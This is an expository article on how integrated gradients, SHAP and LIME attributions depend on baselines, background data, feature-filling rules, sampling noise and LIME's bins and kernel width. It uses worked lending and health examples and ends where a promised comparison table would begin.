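# How baselines, sampling noise and settings change a feature attribution for one prediction

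## Three attribution methods and the settings they need

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to a single prediction. In an example from *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), a model uses five facts about a borrower to estimate the risk of default. One high-income applicant was refused after the model predicted a risk of 0.28, twice its average output of 0.14. The attribution divides the difference between the prediction and the average among the five inputs. It assigns 0.10 to the number of recently opened accounts, 0.03 to the address, and zero (to two decimals) to credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income. Adding these to the average gives 0.27, which matches the prediction up to rounding.

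A refused loan applicant who hears which factors counted will try to change them, so a wrong list can waste their time and perhaps lose them the next loan. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one explanation program twice on the same model and the same refused applicant, and the two lists of the top three factors had none in common.

Those two runs differed only in the random draws inside the explanation method. These draws must be fixed before the method can produce scores, along with other settings that depend on the method. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME are among the best-known methods. In the formulas below, $f$ is the model, $x$ the applicant's inputs, $x_i$ the value of feature $i$, and $d$ the number of features.

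### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients (IG) for neural networks. IG needs gradients, so it would not suit Merrick and Taly's model, which consists of decision trees.

The obvious way to score a feature is to measure how steeply the output changes when the feature changes a little. That fails wherever the model has flattened out. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At a feature value of 2 the slope is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. IG gets around this by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a single input to compare against, such as a black image or the average applicant. IG then collects the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant:

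$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves from its baseline. In the flattened example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is correct.

The scores also add up. Their sum equals the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline, a property with the name completeness:

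$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

A program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so IG has two settings, the baseline and the step count. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise developers to check whether the scores add up as completeness requires, and to use more steps if they don't.

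Checking completeness is a good way to test the step count, but it doesn't test the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that completeness holds for any baseline, so a poor baseline passes as easily as a sensible one. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal in it, and they suggest the black image for object recognition. It is much less clear what a loan applicant with no signal would look like, since an income of zero is itself a signal.

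### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep the applicant's values while the rest count as absent. The trouble is that a model needs all its inputs, so a feature can't simply go missing. SHAP as people usually run it fills the gaps from a background dataset, a set of rows describing other people, and averages the results:

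$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $Z$ is a row from the background and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. To value the coalition of income and credit score, for instance, the program keeps the applicant's own income and credit score, copies everything else from a background row, runs the model, and averages over all the rows. The score of feature $i$ is then the average change in $v$ when that feature joins a coalition:

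$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Completeness holds again, now relative to the average prediction over the background, which is where the 0.14 in the lending example comes from.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two formulas on a small model whose output is the smaller of two features. The input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The first feature is always the smaller along the straight line between them, so IG gives it the full output of 1. In the Shapley calculation, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0 and changing both raises it to 1, so each feature gets one half. Both answers are exact and satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective"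 to prefer either.

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Five features make 32 coalitions, and sixteen make 65,536. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, therefore usually evaluates only a sample of them. It fits a linear function to the values $v(S)$, with this weight on each coalition:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

When KernelSHAP includes every coalition, its fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. It gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, however few coalitions are sampled. So the completeness test, which catches a low step count in IG, can't detect a low coalition count in KernelSHAP.

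SHAP's settings are the background rows, the coalition count, the random seed for the sampling, and the method for filling in absent features. Lundberg and Lee first defined SHAP with a conditional expectation, which fills in absent features with values that are likely given the features present. They then assumed that features are independent to make the computation feasible. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) calls the scores from these two approaches conditional and marginal Shapley values, respectively. The conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

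Explaining one prediction with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows takes roughly 100,000 model evaluations. With these settings, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions once each.

### LIME

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model near one input with a simpler one. It makes perturbed copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant, and fits a linear surrogate model to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution:

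$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k\,\big(f(x_k) - \beta^{\top} z_k\big)^2 + \Omega(\beta), \qquad \pi_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_k^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

There are $n$ perturbed samples $x_k$. Each lies at a distance $D_k$ from the applicant and has a simplified description $z_k$, made of ones and zeros plus a constant for the intercept. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated surrogates.

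For tables of numbers, the ones and zeros come from discretization, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes step by step. LIME cuts each feature into bins using the quantiles of a dataset. To create a perturbed sample, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from inside it. The sample gets a one for each feature that landed in the applicant's own bin and a zero for each that did not. LIME therefore scores statements such as "income is between 40,000 and 60,000" rather than income itself. The distance between a sample and the applicant also depends only on how many features fall in a different bin, so an income anywhere in the applicant's bin counts as identical to the applicant's, even at the far end, and an income one dollar outside the bin counts as different.

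The penalty can take different forms. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features the surrogate may use. If the user doesn't limit the features, tabular LIME applies a ridge penalty, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero. The user has to choose the penalty, sample count, kernel width, bins and random seed.

LIME's scores need not satisfy completeness. Lundberg and Lee showed that KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression with different weights, and they called LIME's choices of weighting and penalty heuristic. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". But *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists variation between repeated runs among the method's known problems.

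### Target quantity and estimation error

Suppose computation were free. The step count, the coalition count and LIME's sample count could all go to infinity, and the random seed would stop mattering. The baseline would matter exactly as much as before. Call the attribution that a method would return under those conditions its target quantity, and call the gap between the target quantity and an actual run the estimation error. If $\theta$ stands for the settings that survive unlimited computation, then two runs differ by

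$$\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2 = \big[\phi(\theta_1) - \phi(\theta_2)\big] + \big[e_1 - e_2\big]$$

where $\phi(\theta)$ is the target quantity and $e$ the estimation error. The first bracket compares answers to two different questions, and no amount of computing will shrink it. The second bracket goes to zero as the budget grows.

Other researchers have made much the same distinction. Chen and colleagues use it to classify 24 Shapley algorithms, separating how an algorithm removes features from how it handles the number of coalitions. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference deliberately, as part of the question, and reporting confidence intervals for the uncertainty from sampling. They also found that several methods for computing Shapley values gave clearly different scores for the same input, even when evaluated exactly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) similarly distinguishes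 "specification mismatch" from "approximation error" in methods that score training examples instead of input features.

The uniqueness theorems for IG and the Shapley value do not determine which question to ask. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supplied new theorems in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, but these apply to methods that already have a baseline. Lundberg and Lee's theorem likewise takes the rule for absent features as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", which seems right.

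| Method | Setting | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| IG | Baseline | Target quantity |
| IG | Step count | Estimation error |
| SHAP | Rule for filling in absent features | Target quantity |
| SHAP | Background chosen on purpose | Target quantity |
| SHAP | Small random background | Both |
| SHAP | Coalition count | Estimation error |
| LIME | Kernel width | Target quantity |
| LIME | Bins, and the data that define them | Target quantity |
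| LIME | Cap on the number of features | Target quantity |
| LIME | Ridge penalty of fixed size | Estimation error |
| LIME | Sample count | Estimation error |
| SHAP, LIME | Random seed | Estimation error |

The small random background is the hard entry to classify. Strictly, any set of rows defines its own value function $v$ and so its own target quantity. But a random handful of rows usually stands in for a larger population, and Chen and colleagues note that it then gives an unbiased estimate that improves with more rows. The refused applicant with two disjoint lists is an example, because the seed in Hwang and colleagues' protocol selects the background rows. If the lender means to compare the applicant with everyone in the training data, both runs estimate the same target quantity, and at most one of the lists can have the top three right. Both lists could be correct if each draw of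 rows is a reference in its own right, but that is hard to defend, since nobody has a reason to compare the applicant with those particular hundred people.

When the background has to be small, Chen and colleagues suggest k-means, which summarizes the data by a few cluster centres, because the centres cover the data better than a few random rows. Hwang and colleagues reply that the centres form a different reference. Scores based on cluster centres look accurate because they vary little from run to run, but they can be far from the scores the full data would give.

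In LIME, a ridge penalty of fixed size has less effect as samples accumulate, because the squared-error term grows with the sample count and the penalty does not. A penalty that grew in proportion to the sample count would change the target quantity. Kernel width changes the target quantity and also affects the error. When the kernel is narrow, most samples carry almost no weight, and Garreau and von Luxburg's guarantee then requires far more of them.

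Repeating a run with the same settings shows sampling error directly. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) reports two independent runs per prediction, each with 200 sampled orderings of the features, and uses the average gap between them to estimate sampling error. Even allowing for that error, the paper's own method came closest to the benchmark. Repetition suits KernelSHAP because the method's error seems to come mostly from sampling: *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found almost no bias over 100 runs of 256 samples each, and variance was often far larger than bias. But it can't reveal errors in IG with a fixed baseline and evenly spaced steps, because that calculation has no random draws. A run with too few steps returns the same wrong scores every time, and only the completeness test or a larger step count will expose them.

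## What the mathematics says about the choice of reference

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how the reference changes the scores even when the computation is exact.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to their savings, both in tens of thousands of dollars, so that $f = x_1 + x_2$. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3 scores 8, and the lender turns them down. In a linear model like this, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the reference:

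$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, which is 1 for both features, and $r_i$ is the reference value. IG gives this result because the slope is the same everywhere along the line. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for SHAP when absent features are filled in independently of the present ones. In that case, $r_i$ is the background average.

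| Reference | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (4, 5) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average approved applicant (7, 4) | −2 | −1 | −3 |

A refusal letter limited to one reason would name savings in the first case and income in the second. Both letters would be accurate, because the applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one. Switching the reference shifts the scores equally for every applicant: the income score falls by 3 points and the savings score rises by 1, because the applicant's own values cancel out of the difference.

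Most models worth explaining also have interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (4, 2), where the output is 8. The slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which changes steadily along the line from the baseline to the input, so its average is the halfway value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - r_1)\,\frac{x_2 + r_2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - r_2)\,\frac{x_1 + r_1}{2}$$

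With a baseline of (1, 1), the scores are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. With a baseline of (3, 0), they are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 3.5 = 7, which reverses the ranking of the two features.

Shapley values give the same answers. From the baseline (1, 1), moving the first feature before the second raises the output by 3, and moving it after the second raises the output by 6, for an average of 4.5. From (3, 0), the increases are 0 and 2, for an average of 1.

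In the linear model, a feature's score depended only on its own reference value, but here it also depends on the other feature's reference value. If the baseline changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the first feature's score falls from 4.5 to 3, even though its own reference value stays the same. A poorly chosen baseline value for one feature can therefore distort the scores of every feature it interacts with.

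The two methods don't always agree, as the earlier example with the smaller of two features showed. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives another example, in which the model cubes the sum of two features and the input (5, 1) is explained against a baseline of zero. IG attributes 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, while the Shapley calculation attributes 170 and 46. The results differ because IG moves all the features together, while the Shapley calculation moves them one at a time. For a smooth model, the Shapley answer would approach the IG answer if each feature's change were split into many tiny steps and each step were treated as a separate player.

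### Features that match the baseline

The IG formula multiplies by $(x_i - x'_i)$, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, however large the model's gradient is for that feature.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a health model to illustrate the problem. The model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a fatal blood sugar of zero and the user picks the common baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of zero. Completeness still holds, so the other features' scores must add up to the whole difference in predicted risk. Similarly, a baseline of (4, 0) in the product example gives the first feature a score of zero and the second all 8, even though halving the first feature would halve the output.

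In images, a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, and a baseline of any other single colour gives none to parts of that colour. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that features close to zero also tend to vanish from the map under a zero baseline, because the attribution is multiplied by their small difference from the baseline. Shapley values with a single baseline also give no credit to a feature that exactly matches it, since replacing a value with an identical one can't change the output.

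A feature that matches the baseline scores zero, which in one sense is right, because the baseline represents absence. But with a black baseline, the black pixels in an image of a killer whale also score zero, even though they are part of the animal.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the same age as a refused applicant, because the applicant can't become younger. Age then scores zero, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. That is helpful as advice, but it would be a poor way to audit the lender, because age would score zero even if the model penalized people for it.

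### Averaging over many references

A background dataset may look like a different kind of reference from a single baseline, but for SHAP it amounts to many baselines with their results averaged. Write $\phi_i(x; z)$ for the Shapley value when a single row $z$ supplies all the absent features. SHAP's value function is an average over background rows, and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts those values with fixed weights. The average therefore passes straight through it:

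$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[\phi_i(x; Z)\big]$$

Merrick and Taly prove this for any reference distribution that doesn't depend on which features are present. Expected gradients, a variant of IG, has the same structure:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; X')\big]$$

In practice, a program draws a random baseline and a random point on the line, takes the slope there, and repeats, instead of computing a full integral for every baseline. This needs more samples than ordinary IG before the scores add up properly. But a black pixel no longer scores zero automatically, because most of the baselines don't match it.

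Averaging the scores from several baselines can give a different result from averaging the baselines first. Suppose the background for the product example has two rows, (1, 1) and (3, 0). The average scores are 2.75 and 4.75, but using the mean row, (2, 0.5), as a single baseline gives 2.5 and 4.5. The totals also differ, at 7.5 and 7, because the average prediction for the two rows is 0.5 while the prediction for the mean row is 1. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that using the mean row is exact for linear models. DeepSHAP, an earlier method, used the mean input as its only baseline for neural networks, where exactness is not guaranteed.

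An average score can also make an influential feature look unimportant. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day received an average score of 3, against 47 for temperature. Yet in over 60% of the comparisons with individual background rows, the hour had the largest score of any feature. Its average was low because its scores were spread widely on both sides of zero and nearly cancelled. This is presumably because that hour is busier than some and quieter than others.

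A small part of the background can also account for nearly all of a score. In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model predicted a low chance of high earnings for a well-educated person with no capital gains. Capital gains scored −0.03 on average, but −0.70 against a cluster of people with large capital gains. That cluster made up about 4% of the background, and it alone produces the −0.03. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of scores before relying on the mean, and grouping references that give similar scores.

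Some researchers disagree over whether a background treats features fairly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If the first is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for half of them, the input (2, 2) gets scores of 0.1 and 0.5. The model treats the features identically and their values are equal, so Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the less typical value did more to move the sum away from its average. That reply seems right if the question is why this person differs from the population.

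### Filling in absent features

The calculations so far have used marginal filling, which ignores the values that are present, rather than conditional filling, which takes them into account. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same value function only when the features are independent, which income and savings surely aren't.

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two features that are always equal, both 0 for half the population and both 1 for the other half. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. For the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

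| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. With conditional filling, a second feature of 1 implies a first feature of 1, so the value rises to 1. With marginal filling, the first feature still comes from the whole population and averages 0.5. Marginal filling therefore gives the first feature a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 0, while conditional filling gives both 0.25.

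A Shapley value can credit an unused feature without violating the Shapley axiom that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The axiom applies to the value function $v$, and under conditional filling the second feature changes $v$ even though it doesn't change $f$.

Janzing and colleagues think this makes conditional filling wrong in principle. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The real characteristics may affect each other, but only the entered numbers cause the output. We can therefore find the effect of one number by changing it and letting the others vary as they normally would. This gives the marginal average and doesn't require knowing how the real characteristics are related. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's independence assumption led them to the right calculation by accident, and researchers who try to improve SHAP by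 modelling the dependence make it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi have a more practical objection. Suppose nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, which could easily happen when incomes are recorded to the dollar. Once the program conditions on any one feature, the only matching row is the applicant's own. The first feature to join the coalition gets the entire difference and the rest get nothing, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same score. They demonstrated this on records of 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used three of ten features. The seven unused features received credit, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but different tolerances gave different scores, so conditional filling adds another setting that changes the target quantity.

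The main argument for conditional filling is that marginal filling relies on the model's outputs for people who can't exist. In the example with two equal features, it uses the output at (1, 0), an input that never occurs, and training does nothing to ensure that this output is sensible. A second model, $g = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, makes the same prediction as $f$ for every real person, because the bracket is always zero. But for the input (1, 1), marginal filling gives scores of 0.5 and 0 for $f$ and 5.5 and −5 for $g$. Conditional filling gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, since it uses only inputs that occur.

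This counts for or against marginal filling depending on what the explanation is for. The two models differ, and the difference would matter a lot if someone falsified one of the inputs. But a doctor or lender who only sees real people may not care about it.

*shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal filling can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, partly because of these implausible inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that both single-baseline and marginal methods put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional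 values the standard, though people usually run KernelSHAP with marginal filling. The same paper notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so any program has to approximate it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces much of the dispute to disagreement over indirect influence, that is, whether a feature should get credit for what it reveals about other features. Both sides can appeal to fairness. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model hires men and nobody else. All the good lifters among its applicants happen to be men. For a man who lifts well, conditional filling gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, so the model appears to use both equally even though it uses only sex. Chen, Janizek and colleagues give an example that favours conditional filling. A lender may have removed a sensitive feature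 from its model but kept others that stand in for it. Conditional filling can expose this by giving the removed feature credit, whereas marginal filling will always give it zero. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find the stand-ins.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they tested one application favoring each choice. The first was a model of loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set them one at a time to the average, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This supports marginal filling for a bank's explanations, but the result was nearly guaranteed by the choice of model. They used a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds they measured, so setting feature $i$ to its average $\mu_i$ changes the output by exactly $\beta_i(x_i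 - \mu_i)$, which is the feature's marginal score.

The second application was a search for genes that affect drug response. It used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by their average conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. This matters because a biologist wants to know about every promising gene, including the ones the model left out. Marginal scores reflected the correlation better when the model was trained with a penalty that spreads the coefficients over correlated genes.

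A third position is that explanations should follow real causes. Janzing and colleagues deliberately ignore how features affect each other in the world, while *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes those effects. If a higher income leads people to save more, for example, then setting income to the applicant's value should also shift the savings that the program fills in. The user must supply this causal knowledge, which becomes part of the question the attribution answers.

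Marginal filling itself comes in several versions. KernelSHAP copies all the absent features from one row, so they stay consistent with each other. Other methods draw each absent feature separately, or treat every possible value as equally likely. Merrick and Taly compared these on a second hiring model, which accepts only men who are good lifters. Half of their population are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The exact scores for a man who lifts well are:

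| How absent features are filled | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Marginal, each feature separately | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Every value equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model requires both features, but being male scores very little in the first three rows because nearly everyone in the population is male. If the reference were a woman who isn't a good lifter, each feature would score 0.5.

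### What the proposed references assume

Every reference involves an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines most of the options for images, and several of them also apply to tabular data.

| Reference | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or a black image | Zero carries no information | Zero can be a meaningful value |
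| Mean input | An average value carries no information | Its prediction may differ from the average prediction |
| Blurred image | Missing information means missing detail | It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Most distant valid image | The baseline should match the input nowhere | It contains a lot of information about the input |
| Uniform noise | All values are equally likely | One draw leaves random blind spots |
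| Gaussian noise around the input | Pixels vary independently | Neighbouring pixels are strongly related |
| Training data | A missing value follows the data | Many of the comparisons may be irrelevant |

The blurred and Gaussian references also need a width, so choosing one of them means choosing another setting as well.

A baseline needs to contain no signal as well as have a near-zero prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could very slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network gives it a zero score for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture would contain traces of the microscope. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. No real word has that vector, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a natural limit.

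Treating all values as equally likely can give strange results for tabular data, even though it sounds neutral. Over 90% of the people in Merrick and Taly's income data have no capital gains, but uniform sampling gives almost every reference person some. Capital gains then receive nearly the whole attribution for someone who has none.

Merrick and Taly prefer to start by choosing a contrast, because people usually explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one. A student with a B+, for example, should learn how their work differed from the A− submissions rather than from everybody's. When Merrick and Taly compared their refused borrower with accepted applicants only, credit score, income and debt ratio all received positive scores instead of zeros.

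*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes asking by default why the model made this prediction rather than a neutral one. For a model that predicts a number, the neutral prediction $f_0$ is the average. The reference is the set of real rows whose predictions are close to $f_0$. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) does the same for SHAP.

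Hentschel's test case is $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 2, but the average input, (0, 0), has a prediction of 1. Since the two terms don't interact, each feature's score is its own term minus the average of that term over the reference. Hentschel's published averages give these scores for the input (0, 0):

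| Reference | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the data | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rows with neutral predictions | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

With the mean input as the reference, there is no difference to explain, because the input is being compared with itself. With either of the other two references, the attributions account for the prediction being 1 below average, but they divide that difference differently among the features. Rows with predictions near 2 tend to have a higher second feature than the population, so an input with an average second feature is low compared with those rows.

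Hentschel calls the neutral rows canonical, meaning that the question alone determines them. That seems too strong, because using the full data as the reference also explains the gap from the average prediction, as the table shows. Preferring rows that are individually neutral is therefore an extra choice. The user must also decide how close to $f_0$ is close enough, and Hentschel suggests a cutoff based on the nearest 5% of predictions. Mixing an applicant's values with those of a neutral row can still describe a person who could not exist. Hentschel accepts that other questions need other references. For a rejected credit application, the reference could be the accepted applications or rows close to the decision threshold.

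*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference for a classifier through the model's output rather than its input, as a prediction with equal probability for every class. Martino and Tschiatschek borrow the reasoning from Tan and colleagues, who argued that having no information means maximum entropy, or the greatest possible uncertainty about the class.

The method still needs actual inputs at which to measure slopes. It starts at the explained input and computes the shortest route from the model's predicted probabilities for that input to equal probabilities, using a standard measure of distance between distributions. It then changes the input in small steps so that the predictions roughly follow this route, and adds up the slopes along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output at the explained input and its output at the end of the path. The prediction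 at the end may not have reached equal probabilities, so this needs a separate check.

This spares the user from choosing a blank image but requires several settings instead, including limits on step size and penalties that keep the image smooth. The microscope warning may apply here too, since the method searches for an input with a particular prediction, and its path could end at one that still looks much like the original.

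Hentschel and FRInGe also define a neutral prediction differently. For a classifier, Hentschel uses the overall share of each class, while FRInGe uses equal probabilities. In Merrick and Taly's lending model, the neutral risk would be about 0.14 under Hentschel's definition and 0.5 under FRInGe's. The refused borrower's risk of 0.28 falls between the two, so under Hentschel's definition the scores would have a positive sum and explain why the borrower is riskier than usual. Under FRInGe's, they would have a negative sum and explain why the risk is below 0.5.

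## What the mathematics says about kernel width and bins in tabular LIME

LIME users don't supply a reference, but the scores still contain a comparison. The bins and the kernel width determine that comparison, and Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula that shows it explicitly.

Tabular LIME divides each feature into $p$ bins. The default is four, each holding a quarter of the data. To draw a sample, LIME picks one bin per feature, with equal chances, and draws a value inside it from a truncated Gaussian, which is a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The curve's mean and spread come from the data in that bin. LIME then fits a linear surrogate to ones and zeros, where $z_j = 1$ if feature $j$ landed in the applicant's bin and $z_j = 0$ if it didn't. A sample with $m$ zeros gets the weight $\pi = e^{-m/(2\nu^2)}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width.

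The LIME library's documentation gives 5,000 as the default number of samples. The $\sigma$ in the general LIME formula given earlier equals $\sqrt{2}\,\nu$.

Each feature outside the applicant's bin multiplies a sample's weight by $w = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, so a sample with $m$ such features has weight $w^m$. A narrow kernel makes $w$ close to 0 and a wide one makes it close to 1.

### What a LIME score measures

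Garreau and von Luxburg worked out where the scores settle as the number of samples grows. They assume that the surrogate has no ridge penalty, that the user has switched off feature selection, and that the applicant's values lie within the range of the data. The score of feature $j$ then approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{c^{-d}}{pc-1}\Big\{p^2c^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] - pc\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f]\Big\}, \qquad c = \frac{1 + (p-1)w}{p}$$

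The expectations are averages over LIME's random samples. In the terms used earlier, $\beta_j$ is LIME's target quantity.

A little algebra makes this much easier to read. The average weight of a sample is $c^d$, so dividing by it turns both expectations into weighted averages, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi$. Under these weights, a feature is in the applicant's bin with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{pc} = \frac{1}{1 + (p-1)w}$$

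Substituting $q$ into the formula gives

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

The score for feature $j$ is the model's weighted average output when the feature is in the applicant's bin, minus the weighted average when it is in any other bin. The other bins are therefore the reference for that feature. The kernel width only determines how often the remaining features stay in the applicant's bins in this comparison.

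The formula does not use the applicant's exact values, so two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a wine dataset, where they could not tell apart the explanations for two inputs that shared every bin. Small changes to an input therefore do not affect the explanation until a value crosses the edge of a bin, when the scores can jump. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these jumps may explain why other researchers found LIME unstable for nearby inputs. LIME also fails completeness partly because the surrogate has one value for all inputs that share every bin, while the model's output usually varies among them.

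A feature that the model never uses gets a score of zero. LIME draws the features independently, so whether an unused feature is in its bin doesn't affect the others, and the two averages are equal. This holds even if the unused feature is strongly correlated with one the model does use. Marginal filling in SHAP also gives unused features a score of zero, and both methods have the drawback of relying on people who couldn't exist. The guarantee covers only features that the model doesn't use for any input. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object that LIME can credit a feature that has no effect near the explained input because the model uses it elsewhere.

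### How the bins change a score

Suppose the model is linear and the slope for one feature is $\lambda$. The other features contribute equally to both averages and cancel, which leaves

$$\beta_j = \lambda\left(\mu^{*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq b^{*}} \mu_b\right)$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the average value that LIME draws in bin $b$, $b^{*}$ is the applicant's bin, and $\mu^{*}$ is the average for that bin.

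If the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An applicant with a value of 0.5 falls in the third bin. The other three bins average −0.83, so the score is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33 times the slope.

With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The applicant is now in the middle bin, which averages 0, and the other four bins together also average 0, so the score is exactly zero no matter how steep the slope is.

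With four bins again, moving the applicant from 0.5 to −0.5 puts them in the second bin, where the score is −3.33 times the slope. This small change in the input flips the score's sign, even though the model is the same.

The table extends the calculation to more values and to ten bins, the library's "decile" option. The last column gives the SHAP score using the same data as background. All the scores assume a slope of 1.

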